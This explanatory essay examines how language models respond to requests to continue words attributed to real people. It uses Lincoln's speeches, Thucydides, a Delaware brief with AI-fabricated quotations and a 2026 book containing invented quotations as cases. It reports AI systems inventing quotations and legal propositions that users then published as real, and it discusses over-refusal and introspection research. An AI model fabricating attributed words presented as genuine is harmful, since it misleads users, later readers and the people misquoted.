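# How language models should behave when asked to complete text attributed to a real person

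## What a request to continue someone's words asks for

Attributed text is text presented as the words of a named real person, whether or not that person produced them. Examples include a line on a poster with a president's name under it and an open letter with a senator's name at the top. People often give a language model the opening of such a text and ask for the rest. The text the model adds is called a continuation. It is recall if it reproduces words from the model's training data or a retrieved source, and an invented continuation if the model composes it and it matches no record of what the person said or wrote.

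A language model writes recalled and invented text equally fluently, so a reader usually cannot tell them apart. Invention is not always a fault, because some users want new words rather than the person's actual ones. Both kinds of user may type the same opening.

### From predicting text to answering people

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product of single steps:

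$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers adjust a model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next in each document of a vast collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. This task is called next-token prediction, and a model trained only this way is a base model. *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the result to an "incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". The training rewards likely text, and a forged letter in the collection counts as much as a genuine one of the same length.

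Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a base model cannot complete a well-known politician's speeches without some model of that politician, much as continuing a forum thread means simulating the goals and writing styles of the people in it. They call these simulated characters personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. It is still a hypothesis that pre-training teaches models to simulate speakers, but researchers already use base models as if it were true. To imitate a particular Reddit user, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives a base model the thread so far, ending with that user's name and a colon, and lets it continue without any instruction.

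If someone gives a base model the words "Dear friends," followed by a senator's name, the model continues with the sort of letter that tends to follow such an opening. It might reproduce a real letter from its training data, but because the opening is so common, it is more likely to produce a new one with plausible opinions. It makes no difference whether a historian, a satirist or the senator's press aide typed the words, because a base model has only the beginning of a document to work from and no request.

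Unlike a model that has only been pre-trained, an assistant responds to requests. In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging false or harmful ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the company's models after this training as designed to play only one participant in the conversation. The senator's name and "Dear friends," therefore reach the assistant as a message from someone who wants something. It can reply by writing the rest of the letter or by asking which letter the user means.

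The change from base model to assistant is probably shallower than it looks. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available chat models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activations. The largest difference was between roles close to the ordinary assistant, such as consultant and evaluator, and fantastical ones, such as bard and leviathan. When the researchers pushed the activations a little away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to take on a role completely and stop identifying themselves as AI. The researchers could examine the base version of only one of the three models, and they found nearly the same pattern there. They conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant persona. The roles were character types, not named people, so the experiment bears on attributed text only indirectly. Still,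 it suggests that the ability to continue in someone else's voice survives post-training, which leaves open the question of when an assistant should use it.

### Four requests that can look alike

What the request asks for depends largely on whether the rest of the text already exists and on who will take responsibility for the finished text. Four kinds of request differ on these points.

Some requests to continue a person's words ask the model to recall a known passage. A user who types "Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought forth" almost certainly wants the rest of Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, and a continuation is right if it matches what Lincoln wrote.

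Even the Gettysburg Address exists in more than one version. The Library of Congress, in *Abraham Lincoln*, counts five known manuscript copies. Lincoln gave two to his secretaries, John Nicolay and John Hay, and wrote the other three for charitable purposes well after the ceremony. The Library of Congress notes "numerous variations in words and punctuation" between the Nicolay and Hay copies alone. According to ExplorePAHistory, Lincoln's *Collected Works* recognises six principal versions, one of them the Associated Press's newspaper report. The differences are slight. The best known is that the phrase "under God" in the last sentence is missing from the Nicolay copy but present in later versions. Most reprints follow the Bliss copy, which is kept in the White House and is the only one Lincoln signed.

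A model can recall the Bliss copy of the Gettysburg Address perfectly and still seem to have added two words when the user checks it against the Nicolay copy, even though both are authentic. A blend of the two would be stranger, because every phrase would be Lincoln's but he never wrote that version of the speech. These differences don't matter to most users, but a model helping someone prepare an inscription or a scholarly edition would need to say which copy it is following.

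**Completing a real text whose remainder is lost or never existed.** On 29 May 1856 Lincoln spoke in Bloomington, Illinois, at the convention that launched the state's Republican Party. According to tradition, the reporters were so absorbed that they forgot to take notes, and the address became known as his "Lost Speech". No text in Lincoln's hand survives. The only contemporary account of what he said is a one-paragraph summary in the *Alton Weekly Courier* of 5 June 1856, reproduced in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Summary of Speech at Bloomington, Illinois, 29 May 1856*. The only phrase the *Courier* put in quotation marks, "Liberty and Union, now and forever, one and inseparable", is from a Senate speech Daniel Webster gave in 1830.

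Forty years later, in September 1896, *McClure's Magazine* published a full text of the speech. Henry C. Whitney, a lawyer who had worked the same court circuit as Lincoln, had written it up from notes he said he took in the hall. The claims for it were modest at first. An introduction from the period, reprinted in *Abraham Lincoln spoke at Major's Hall in Bloomington, Illinois in 1856* (2018), concedes that Whitney "does not claim that he has made a perfect report", but maintains that the argument is correct and many of the expressions exact. Joseph Medill, editor of the *Chicago Tribune*, had been at the convention and vouched for the text's "remarkable accuracy" in a letter. But he also admitted there that he had stopped taking notes after the first eight or ten minutes, and that some passages seemed to him more elaborate than the speech he had heard.

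Others who had known Lincoln well rejected Whitney's text. Lincoln's former secretary Nicolay called it a fraud with nothing of Lincoln's style, and Lincoln's son Robert agreed. The historian Paul Angle later judged it a fabrication. Roy Basler, who edited the *Collected Works*, left it out as not "worthy of serious consideration", and the editors of the Papers of Abraham Lincoln have followed him. Opinion is clearly against Whitney, although no transcript exists to check his text against.

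The reconstruction still circulates under Lincoln's name. In 1897 the Republican Club of the City of New York printed 500 copies as a dinner souvenir, *Abraham Lincoln's Lost Speech, May 29, 1856*, with the claim in its preface that Medill "confirms the accuracy" of the report. Project Gutenberg, a free online library, now carries the souvenir and lists Abraham Lincoln as its author. A plaque at the site of the hall gives a defiant line about not leaving the Union as the speech's "generally accepted" last words. In Whitney's version, the wording around that line is different, and another paragraph follows it.

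If the Gutenberg text is in a model's training data, the model could reproduce it word for word when asked for the Lost Speech. Even if the model recalled the text accurately, it could still credit Lincoln with sentences he never spoke, because the text itself may be wrong. Requests for this speech can also call for different responses. One user might be content with the *Courier*'s summary, another might want Whitney's version with a warning about its reliability, and a third might want a new attempt at what Lincoln could have said.

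Some texts have no missing part to find. If a writer died halfway through a letter, any ending is somebody else's composition. The user may not know this, since people who ask a model to "finish the quote" often assume that an ending exists.

**Composing new text in someone's voice.** A user might ask a chatbot to write a statement under a living politician's name, using words the politician has not produced. The result is usually judged by how closely the vocabulary, the habits of argument and perhaps the opinions match the politician's own. A teacher might want the statement for a mock debate, a comedy writer for a sketch, and a campaign worker to rehearse answers to an opponent. Someone else might want to post it as real. A closer likeness would serve that person too, so the assistant cannot guard against misuse by imitating the politician well.

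The user may also be looking for an existing text. Politicians publish many open letters, and plenty of them begin with "Dear friends,". A user who types those words and a senator's name may be trying to find a letter the senator actually sent last spring. If the assistant treats the request as an exercise in style and writes a convincing letter, the user ends up with a fabricated quotation, invented words presented as a real person's own, though neither the user nor the assistant intended this.

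**Ghostwriting for the named person.** In the last running example, a tenant has written two paragraphs of a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, with the tenant's own name at the bottom, and asks the assistant to finish it. Like the earlier examples, this is attributed text with its ending missing, but here the named person is the one asking. They will read the draft, change what they dislike and send it as their own, which makes the words theirs in the sense that matters. There is no earlier record for the continuation to match. The risk is narrower here. The model may add a date or a promise by the landlord that the tenant never mentioned, and the tenant may not notice.

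Ghostwriting also covers people who write on someone else's behalf, such as an assistant answering an employer's mail or a press aide drafting for a politician. The aide may send a chatbot exactly the same request as the satirist or the forger. The difference is that the aide has the politician's permission, but the chatbot can't verify this from the conversation, since the forger can also claim to have it.

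### What the assistant can do, and for whom it matters

An assistant can respond to any of these openings in several ways. It can continue the text without comment. It can decline, with or without offering an alternative such as a summary of the person's known views. It can hedge, giving the continuation while saying how unsure it is that the words are authentic. It can label the continuation as invented. If it has a search tool, it can look up the source before it answers. It can also combine these responses. For example, it might look for the senator's letter, fail to find it, say so, and offer a labelled draft. Or it can ask the user a question first, which takes one extra message but would often show which of the four kinds of request the user is making.

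Warning that a quotation may not be exact is different from labeling it as invented. The warning suits a half-remembered passage of the Gettysburg Address, because the model may have some of the real words wrong. It would be misleading on a statement the model has just composed, because it implies that an original exists.

The choice affects people besides the user. Someone may copy the text into a slide or a social media post without its label, and people who read it there have an interest in knowing what the person really said. The person named may have to answer for opinions they do not hold, or their real statements may circulate alongside imitations. A living politician can issue a denial, but the dead depend on others to object, as Lincoln's son and his old secretary did to Whitney's speech.

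A model can harm users by inventing a quotation or by refusing a request it should have met, which is called over-refusal. A student who pastes an invented line into an essay as a quotation has a problem when the teacher looks for the source. A tenant gets no help with a letter about a boiler if the assistant refuses to finish it because it contains a real person's name. OpenAI lists protection from legal and reputational harm among its aims, along with being useful to the people who use its models. A fabricated statement by a senator puts that protection at risk, and a pointless refusal makes the model less useful. A developer also cannot decide each case on its merits, because the aide, the satirist and the forger may all send the same message and will all get the behaviour the developer trained in response to it.

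## Quotation, paraphrase, imitation and forgery

A sentence with a senator's name under it may be a quotation, a paraphrase, an imitation or a forgery, and the wording alone may not show which. That depends on what someone claims by presenting it under that name. The same continuation can therefore be harmless in a comedy sketch and false in a news report.

### What each form claims

Anyone who quotes directly claims that the named person used those exact words. Even replacing a quoted word with a synonym can make a true sentence false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *Quotation* (2005) gives the example "'Bachelor' has eight letters", which is no longer true if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor".

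A writer who paraphrases, which philosophers call quoting indirectly, claims less than one who quotes directly. For example, a writer who reports that the philosopher W. V. Quine said that quotation has an anomalous feature claims only that Quine expressed this thought. The report can be true even if Quine used other words or took a page to say it, but it is false if he never expressed the thought.

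Newspapers often combine quotation and paraphrase in what philosophers call mixed quotation, where the reporter's own sentence includes a few quoted words. An example is "Quine said that quotation 'has a certain anomalous feature'". The writer claims both that Quine expressed the thought and that he used those five words for part of it.

Text can be presented as someone's words without quotation marks. Writers can use italics or indentation instead, and speakers usually don't mark quotations at all. Attributed text often has no marks either, because readers can tell from a signature at the bottom of a letter whose words they are reading and whom "I" refers to. If a chatbot's reply opens with "Dear friends," and closes with a senator's name, anyone who doesn't know where it came from will read it as the senator's own words.

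Someone who writes an imitation doesn't claim that the person imitated said the words or expressed the ideas in them. People judge a parody of a politician by its likeness, and it can be excellent without containing anything the politician ever said or thought. A forgery could have the same text as a parody, but the forger claims, as someone quoting directly does, that the words are the person's own. The forger knows this is false and wants readers to believe it.

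Forgery requires intent to deceive, so not every fabricated quotation is a forgery. A student who includes a chatbot's invented quotation in an essay, believing it to be real, attributes made-up words to a real person but does not commit forgery.

### Translated and tidied quotations

People accept many quotations that are not word for word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is fine to report that Kant said concepts without intuition "are empty" and to add that his actual words were "sind leer". It would be odd to quote Quine, who wrote in English, and then add that he didn't use the quoted words. The entry leaves open exactly what quotation marks require. In the Kant example, they cover only two words. The rest of the report is a fairly loose paraphrase, since Kant's sentence begins "Gedanken ohne Inhalt", which means "thoughts without content".

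Interviewers tidy quotations too. They remove ums and fix slips of grammar, and few readers would feel cheated to learn this. Tidying becomes a problem when it changes what the speaker was willing to claim. "I suppose" and "probably" can look like clutter in a transcript, but removing them makes the speaker's claim stronger. A model asked to clean up a transcript could easily make this mistake, since the smoother sentence is often the more definite one. Defamation law governs how much a journalist can alter a quotation before the speaker has a case in court.

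Translators and interviewers both start from something the person said or wrote, and a doubtful reader can check their version against the original text or recording. A continuation invented by a language model has no original to check. People's tolerance for translated and tidied quotations therefore does not extend to it, and a model should not present a sentence it made up as a loose translation or paraphrase.

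### Speeches that fit the occasion

The Greek historian Thucydides had no transcripts for the many speeches in his history of the war between Athens and Sparta, written in the fifth century BC. He explains in passage 1.22 that he had heard some himself and learned of others from informants, but neither he nor they could remember the exact words. In Richard Crawley's translation, one of three presented in *Thucydides 1.22* (Lehmann, 2015), he says he gave the speakers what was "in my opinion demanded of them" by each occasion, while staying as near as he could to "the general sense" of their actual words.

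These two aims can conflict. A paraphrase has to preserve the general sense of a speech, but Thucydides judged for himself what the occasion demanded, and the real speaker might not have said it. If an envoy argued badly, Thucydides had to choose between reporting the poor argument and supplying a better one. A reader can't tell from the speech which he did.

Three translations of the same Greek sentence differ slightly on what Thucydides promised. Rex Warner also has "general sense", but in Eckart Schütrumpf's version Thucydides keeps to "the whole reasoning" of what the speakers said, which sounds stricter. A model that quotes Thucydides in English should therefore name the translator, much as it may need to say which copy of the Gettysburg Address it is following.

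By the definitions above, the speeches are partly paraphrase and partly Thucydides' own composition, though he presents them as direct quotation. They are not forgeries, because he told his readers what he was doing, but he did so only once, near the start of a long book. Many people come across the most famous speech, Pericles' Funeral Oration, on its own and under Pericles' name. Even a model that recites the oration perfectly is giving the user Thucydides' text, and nobody knows how much of it Pericles said.

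Henry Whitney's version of Lincoln's Lost Speech also reached many readers without the reservations that first came with it. Going by those reservations, it was a paraphrase with some unmarked direct quotation. A reader who finds it under Lincoln's name alone could reasonably take all of it as direct quotation.

Whether Whitney's text is a forgery depends on what he believed, and no surviving evidence settles that. If he knowingly made the speech up, Nicolay was right to call it a fraud. But Whitney may have filled out some old notes and, forty years later, mistaken the result for a memory. In that case he was not a forger, but many of the sentences might still not be Lincoln's, so the text would be no more useful to someone who only wants to know what Lincoln said.

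### Removing the quotation marks

In January 2026 a lawyer in Delaware corrected a brief in a way that turned false quotations into false paraphrases. According to the judge's order of 1 July (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*), he filed the brief on 22 January, and five days later the other side pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and legal propositions that an AI tool had apparently made up. The next day he acknowledged using generative AI to revise the text, admitted that he had not verified the citations, and filed a corrected version. He had removed the quotation marks around the erroneous statements of law but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases unchanged.

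One of those cases was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 decision about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. The corrected brief still cited it for the principle that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, almost always have financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. The case is real, but Will found no such principle in the decision, although the lawyer had told the court that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

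When the lawyer deleted the quotation marks, he stopped claiming that the courts had used those exact words, but he still claimed that they had made those points. The second claim matters more in a brief because judges rely on what earlier decisions held. Judge Will wrote that he had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". She told him to explain why and to say whether he had personally reviewed the opinions before he filed the correction. The commentator Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) that on 13 November she ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not penalize his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

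A chatbot can make the same false repair when a user questions a quotation, by dropping the quotation marks and replying that the person "essentially argued" the same thing. The paraphrase is better than the quotation only if the person did argue that. To establish this, the chatbot would have to check something the person said rather than reword a sentence it made up.

### Is an invented continuation a lie?

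It might seem that a model that composes words on request has claimed nothing and so cannot have lied. This argument rests on a distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. *Claude's Constitution* defines a sincere assertion as a claim that the speaker genuinely puts forward as true. An assertion is performative if both sides understand that it does not directly express the speaker's own views. Claude's honesty norms cover only sincere assertions, so Claude is not lying when it writes a persuasive essay or plays a role at a user's request, even if what it writes is false.

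For attributed text, the argument goes like this:

1. Lying requires a sincere assertion.
2. Finishing a text on request is a performance, not a sincere assertion.
3. So a model that supplies an invented continuation does not lie.

Askell and colleagues call a claim "sincere" if the speaker puts it forward as their own, even if the speaker believes it is false. Premise 1 therefore means that nobody can lie without making such a claim. Philosophers, however, usually call people sincere when they believe what they say, which makes a lie an insincere assertion.

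Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an assertion. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) examines, you lie when you make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement need not be an assertion. In one of the entry's examples, a man with no girlfriend is asked about it by a friend who suspects he is secretly dating someone. He says ironically that of course he has a girlfriend, hoping the friend will conclude that he does. On the traditional definition he has lied, and so has a novelist who wants readers to take an invented story for a true one in disguise.

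The philosopher Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, reports growing agreement that a liar need not intend to deceive. In his view, a liar must assert something and so take responsibility for its truth. If a model used a fictional sketch as cover to make the user believe that a politician really said the lines, it would be lying on the traditional definition, which requires an intent to deceive, and premise 1 would be false. On Marsili's account, whether it was lying would depend on whether it had asserted anything. Most invented continuations are not like this, so the argument doesn't depend on this case.

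Some philosophers would reach the conclusion more directly, by denying that language models can assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. They argue that base models don't meet the first requirement, and that models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but still don't meet the second. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position and call chatbots "proto-assertors".

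*AI assertion*, by Butlin and Viebahn, is about what it takes to assert something. If they are right, a chatbot can't lie, whether or not it is performing. It can still give a user a false quotation, because a sentence may be false even if nobody has asserted it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the view that what chatbots write can be true or false, without assuming that they perform speech acts.

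The weakest part of the argument is the idea that finishing a text is a performance, because a continuation can involve both the claims in the text and the claim that the named person said them. A model that recites the Gettysburg Address is not asserting that the nation was conceived in liberty, and the user knows that this is Lincoln's claim. But if the user asked how the address goes on, the reply is also a claim about what Lincoln said, and in making that claim the model isn't performing.

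A model can present text as Lincoln's words without writing "Lincoln said". Marsili points out that people can lie by nodding, or by saying only "For you" while indicating a letter. When a user asks "How does the rest go?", a reply of a few lines can convey just as clearly that those lines are the actual continuation.

Anthropic's definition of a performative assertion also requires both sides to know what the model is doing. A comedy writer who asks for a fake speech knows that the model will make it up. But a student may type the opening of a real speech believing that the model remembers the rest. If the model invents the rest, the student doesn't know, so the reply is not performative in Anthropic's sense. Premise 2 is therefore true for the comedy writer and false for the student, even if they typed the same words.

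Even so, the model probably hasn't lied to the student. Lying normally requires believing that the statement is false, and a model may invent a line without having anything that amounts to such a belief. Its behavior is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which Marsili describes as asserting something without having assessed whether it is true. Some writers Marsili cites class this as misleading rather than lying.

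Marsili treats insincerity as a matter of degree and suggests that it begins when a speaker is more confident that a statement is false than that it is true. A model that gave the line without comment, even though its internal state strongly indicated that the line was invented, would be closer to lying than a model with no indication either way, although the student would end up with the same false belief in both cases.

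Anthropic's standard of honesty requires more than not lying. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and never try to create false impressions, even through technically true statements or misleading implications. Philosophers similarly distinguish lying from misleading. In one of Marsili's examples, a student tells the dean that a professor was sober during yesterday's lecture, which is true but suggests that on other days he isn't. On the traditional definition, leaving something out is not lying either. A model that gives no source for a line might therefore avoid lying and still give the user the wrong idea.

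A model does not lie when it invents a real person's words for a user who knows they are invented. This covers a fake speech for a comedy writer and a statement for a mock debate. If the model can't tell whether the user knows this, it can say that the words are invented.

The tenant's letter about the boiler is slightly different, because the tenant will send it and mean what it says. Butlin and Viebahn discuss using AI systems to generate "proxy assertions" on behalf of people, and the letter seems to be one. If it gives the wrong date for the breakdown, the tenant is the one who has told the landlord something false.

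### Readers who see only the text

Suppose the comedy writer knows that the model invented the politician's speech. The model has been honest with the writer. A week later, someone else finds the speech online with the politician's name on it and no mention that it was written for a sketch.

Definitions of lying are of little help to this reader. On the traditional definition, people can lie only to those they are addressing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying gives the example of two men who believe the FBI is listening to their phone call. One tells the other a false pick-up time to fool the agents. He is trying to deceive the agents, but he isn't lying to them, because he isn't addressing them. But someone who publishes a false report is addressing everyone who reads it and can lie to all of them.

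On this view, the model addressed only the comedy writer. Whoever posts the speech as genuine is addressing the public, so any lie is the poster's. Similarly, when a customer types false answers to a bank's questions into a cash machine, the customer is lying to the bank and the machine only passes the answers on.

But later readers are easier to foresee than FBI agents on a wiretap. The agents are listening to a private call, while someone who asks for a speech or an open letter is asking for something meant for an audience. A fabricated quotation can also arise without anyone lying or setting out to forge one. The writer might post the speech for followers who get the joke, one of them might share it, and a stranger might then take it for real.

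Askell and colleagues treat Claude's obligations to people outside the conversation as a question of harm. They write that Claude's honesty principles "solely pertain to Claude's own assertions". In a separate part of the document, they ask Claude not to produce deceptive essays or other artefacts, and not to help people who want to deceive. There, Claude has to weigh the benefits of a request against factors such as the likelihood of harm and the number of people it might affect.

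This seems the right place for the problem, since telling the comedy writer that the text is invented doesn't protect the stranger who reads it later. It also gives later readers weaker protection than the user, because Anthropic wants honesty towards the user to be nearly absolute, whereas the stranger's interests are one consideration among several. An invented speech for a classroom debate would clearly be acceptable, but the same speech laid out as a press release a few days before an election might not be, even if the user knew it was made up.

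## Why models invent quotations and how these reach print

Only some of the false quotations that come from language models are deliberate forgeries. In several of the best-documented recent cases, a writer or reporter believed the invented words were real and published them. The mistake is easy to make because a model uses the same calculation to recite a famous speech and to invent a quotation.

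### Remembered and invented words

A language model reproduces a speech by predicting each word from the words before it, not by looking up the text. During pre-training, the developer's software makes small adjustments to the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its predictions. When a passage appears many times in the training text, these adjustments add up until each word makes the next almost certain. Researchers call this memorisation. The Gettysburg Address appears in so many textbooks and web pages that after "Four score and seven years" a large model gives nearly all the probability to "ago".

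Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the openings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models continued them word for word. Exact recall was more common in larger models, when a passage appeared many times in the data, or when the opening was longer. Three full sentences from a senator's real letter may fit only that letter, whereas "Dear friends," fits thousands. Even with the longer opening, the model can recall the rest only if the letter was in its training data, and probably only if it appeared there often.

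Language models memorise texts very unevenly. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that most of the models they tested had not memorised most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of a few very popular ones, including the first Harry Potter novel. Models have probably also memorised a politician's most famous speech more completely than the same politician's remarks at a county fair.

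When a model has no memorised passage to follow, its predictions reflect the person's usual subjects, vocabulary and opinions, along with what speeches or letters of that kind tend to contain. Each new token has to fit the ones before it, so the result is coherent. It reads as smoothly as a recited passage because the model has learned grammar and style best.

A person's views are also easier for a model to learn than their exact words. Suppose a hundred articles report, each in different words, that a senator opposes a bridge toll, and only two of them print the sentence the senator spoke. The model will learn the opinion much better than the sentence. If a user then asks for a quotation about the toll, the model may well produce one that states the senator's position fairly but in words the senator never used. Someone who knows the senator's record would find nothing odd in it.

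Passages that a model has only partly memorised lead to another kind of error. The model may reproduce the first sentence of a speech correctly and then choose a wrong word. Unless it revises its draft, the rest of the text has to fit that mistake, and the model can drift from recall into invention mid-sentence. The user can't see where this happens, and may trust the rest too much because they recognised the opening.

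### The probability of a whole continuation

The difference between recall and invention shows up in the probabilities. Suppose a continuation is 20 tokens long, which is about 15 English words, and the model gives every token the same probability *p*. The probability of the whole continuation is *p* multiplied by itself 20 times:

$$P(\text{continuation}\mid\text{opening})=p^{20}$$

Small differences at each step become very large over a passage. The last column of this table is for 300 tokens, roughly the length of the Gettysburg Address.

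| Probability of each token | Whole continuation, 20 tokens | Whole continuation, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | about 2 in 100 trillion |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | practically zero |

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it would get a 20-token phrase right about four times in five, but the whole address only about one time in twenty. To recite the address reliably, it must give the correct token a probability very close to 1 at every step. This assumes that the software draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable token instead, the model recites the address perfectly as long as the correct token ranks first at every step, even with a probability of 0.6.

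When each token has a probability of 0.5, the continuation is one of an enormous number that would have served about as well. This is fine when the user wants the model to compose a letter, since any particular good letter is improbable. But it means that repeating the request several times is a rough way to tell recall from invention, because a memorised passage should come back in the same words, while an invented one will probably change.

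The formula gives the probability of the words after a certain opening, not the probability that the named person said them, so it is not a test of whether a quotation is authentic. Some text is predictable because it is conventional. When a candidate thanks family, volunteers and voters at the end of a speech, a model can predict much of the wording without having seen the speech. But a genuine letter that one local newspaper printed once may get a very low probability because the model never memorised it.

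Quotations with more than one authentic version cause a smaller problem. Lincoln's copies of the Gettysburg Address differ on whether the last sentence contains "under God". Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between the two versions at that point and assigns 0.99 to each of the other 19 tokens. Each version then has a probability of about 0.41 instead of 0.82, although Lincoln wrote both.

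Popular misquotations are the most serious difficulty, because models memorise them too. Many people credit Voltaire with the promise to defend "to the death your right to say it". The English writer Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote the line in *The Friends of Voltaire* (1906) to sum up his attitude. She put it in quotation marks and readers took it for his, though she later explained that the words were her own. The line has been reprinted for more than a century, so a model can complete it with near certainty. The completion then matches the training data but wrongly attributes the words to Voltaire.

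The training data usually contains corrections as well. A model that completes the line when asked how Voltaire's saying goes may still correctly name Hall when asked who wrote it. The first question resembles pages of inspirational quotations, which rarely discuss sources, while the second resembles articles about misquotations, which nearly always do.

New errors can enter the data in the same way. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying false AI output, describes a possible feedback loop in which AI-generated inaccuracies pollute later models' training data. If enough websites copy an invented quotation, a later model could memorise it. The model would then give the same wording every time, so repeating the request would no longer reveal that the quotation was invented.

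### Whether a model can detect its own inventions

A model that could tell when it was inventing something could warn the user. Researchers have found signs of this ability, though mostly with facts and references, which are easier to mark right or wrong than the wording of a quotation.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had models list books and articles on a subject and then asked repeatedly who had written each one. The models tended to name the same authors each time for real works, but often gave different names for invented ones. A user could test a quotation similarly by asking in several separate conversations when and where the person said it. Inconsistent answers would suggest that the quotation is invented, but consistent answers would be weaker evidence that it is real, because the false story attached to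 a popular misquotation can be as well known as the misquotation itself.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied the internal activations of openly available models as they processed the names of athletes, films, cities and songs. Some patterns of activation appeared for names about which the model could recall facts, and others for names it did not recognise. When the researchers artificially strengthened the patterns for unrecognised names, the chat model refused questions about familiar ones. Strengthening the patterns for known names made it invent facts about unfamiliar names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers had found these patterns in the base model, which suggests that post-training put an existing signal to a new use.

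In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A part of the network that leads the model to say it can't answer is active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress it. The researchers made up the name Michael Batkin and asked the model which sport he played. Nothing suppressed the default, and the model declined to guess. When they asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that other people had written. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model could not recall a paper of his.

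The distinction between a familiar name and a familiar fact matters for attributed text because a model can have plenty of information about a senator but no memory of a particular letter. If the same mechanism governs quotations, which neither study tested, invention would be a particular risk with well-known people, because their names make the model less likely to decline. It might handle an obscure councillor better, by saying that it doesn't know of the speech it was asked to quote.

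Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, studied a problem closer to invented quotations. They used web searches to label which names, dates and citations in long answers were invented, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect the invented ones from the model's activations. Given one invented item and one genuine one, a probe for Llama 3.3 70B would rate the invented one as more suspicious 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A rival method, which generates several answers and compares their meanings, would do so 71 per cent of the time.

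The result is encouraging because false citations resemble false quotations. But a quotation can be invented even when every name and date is correct. The probe is also separate from the model, and the signal it reads in the model's activations may never affect what the model tells the user, partly because training encourages models to guess.

Users who suspect that a quotation is invented tend to ask the chatbot whether it made the words up. Lindsey (2025) tested something like this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by inserting an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asking whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called the word an accident, but more often accepted it as intentional if Lindsey had also planted the idea of that word in the model's earlier activations. Its answer therefore depended partly on its internal state, not only on the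 visible text. In another experiment, even the best models noticed a planted idea only about 20 per cent of the time.

These experiments all used older models, and current ones may be better at recognising their own inventions. On this evidence, a chatbot's answer to "Did you make that up?" is some evidence, but much weaker than finding the source. A model would also be right to answer no if it had memorised a misquotation, such as the Voltaire line that Hall made up.

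### Invented quotations in a book about truth

In the publishing cases of 2025 and 2026, where the cause is known, users wanted help with research, editing, summarising or extracting quotations from a source. No user in any of these cases is known to have asked a model to continue someone's words. But the model still wrote its answers one token at a time. Once an answer contains an expert's name and an opening quotation mark, a likely continuation is the sort of thing that expert says, whatever the user asked for.

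Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of what is true, came out in May 2026. Within a week, The New York Times reported more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the parts it had reviewed (*Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*). Rosenbaum admitted to a "handful" and said he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, as the book's acknowledgments disclosed. In October, he wrote that 26 quotations had failed scrutiny (Rosenbaum, 2026, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*).

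The technology journalist Kara Swisher told The New York Times that she had never said the words the book attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations credited to one of her books did not appear there and were also wrong about the science. One described young people as integrating "emotional and social signals". That may sound like something a psychologist would say, but it contradicts Barrett's view that signals are not emotional or social in themselves and that the brain gives them that meaning.

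A quotation from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was authentic but wrongly sourced. The book cited her *Artificial Unintelligence*, but she had said it in a 2023 radio interview. This error is milder than misattribution because the words are hers, but a reader who looked for them in *Artificial Unintelligence* would reasonably conclude that they were invented.

The philosopher Lee McIntyre had said the first part of the quotation attributed to him but not, as far as he knew, the second, which contained the phrase "societal value". He thought the ideas were consistent with his work and that the second part would have been acceptable as a paraphrase, without quotation marks. A paraphrase would still have misrepresented Barrett, because she rejects the view attributed to her.

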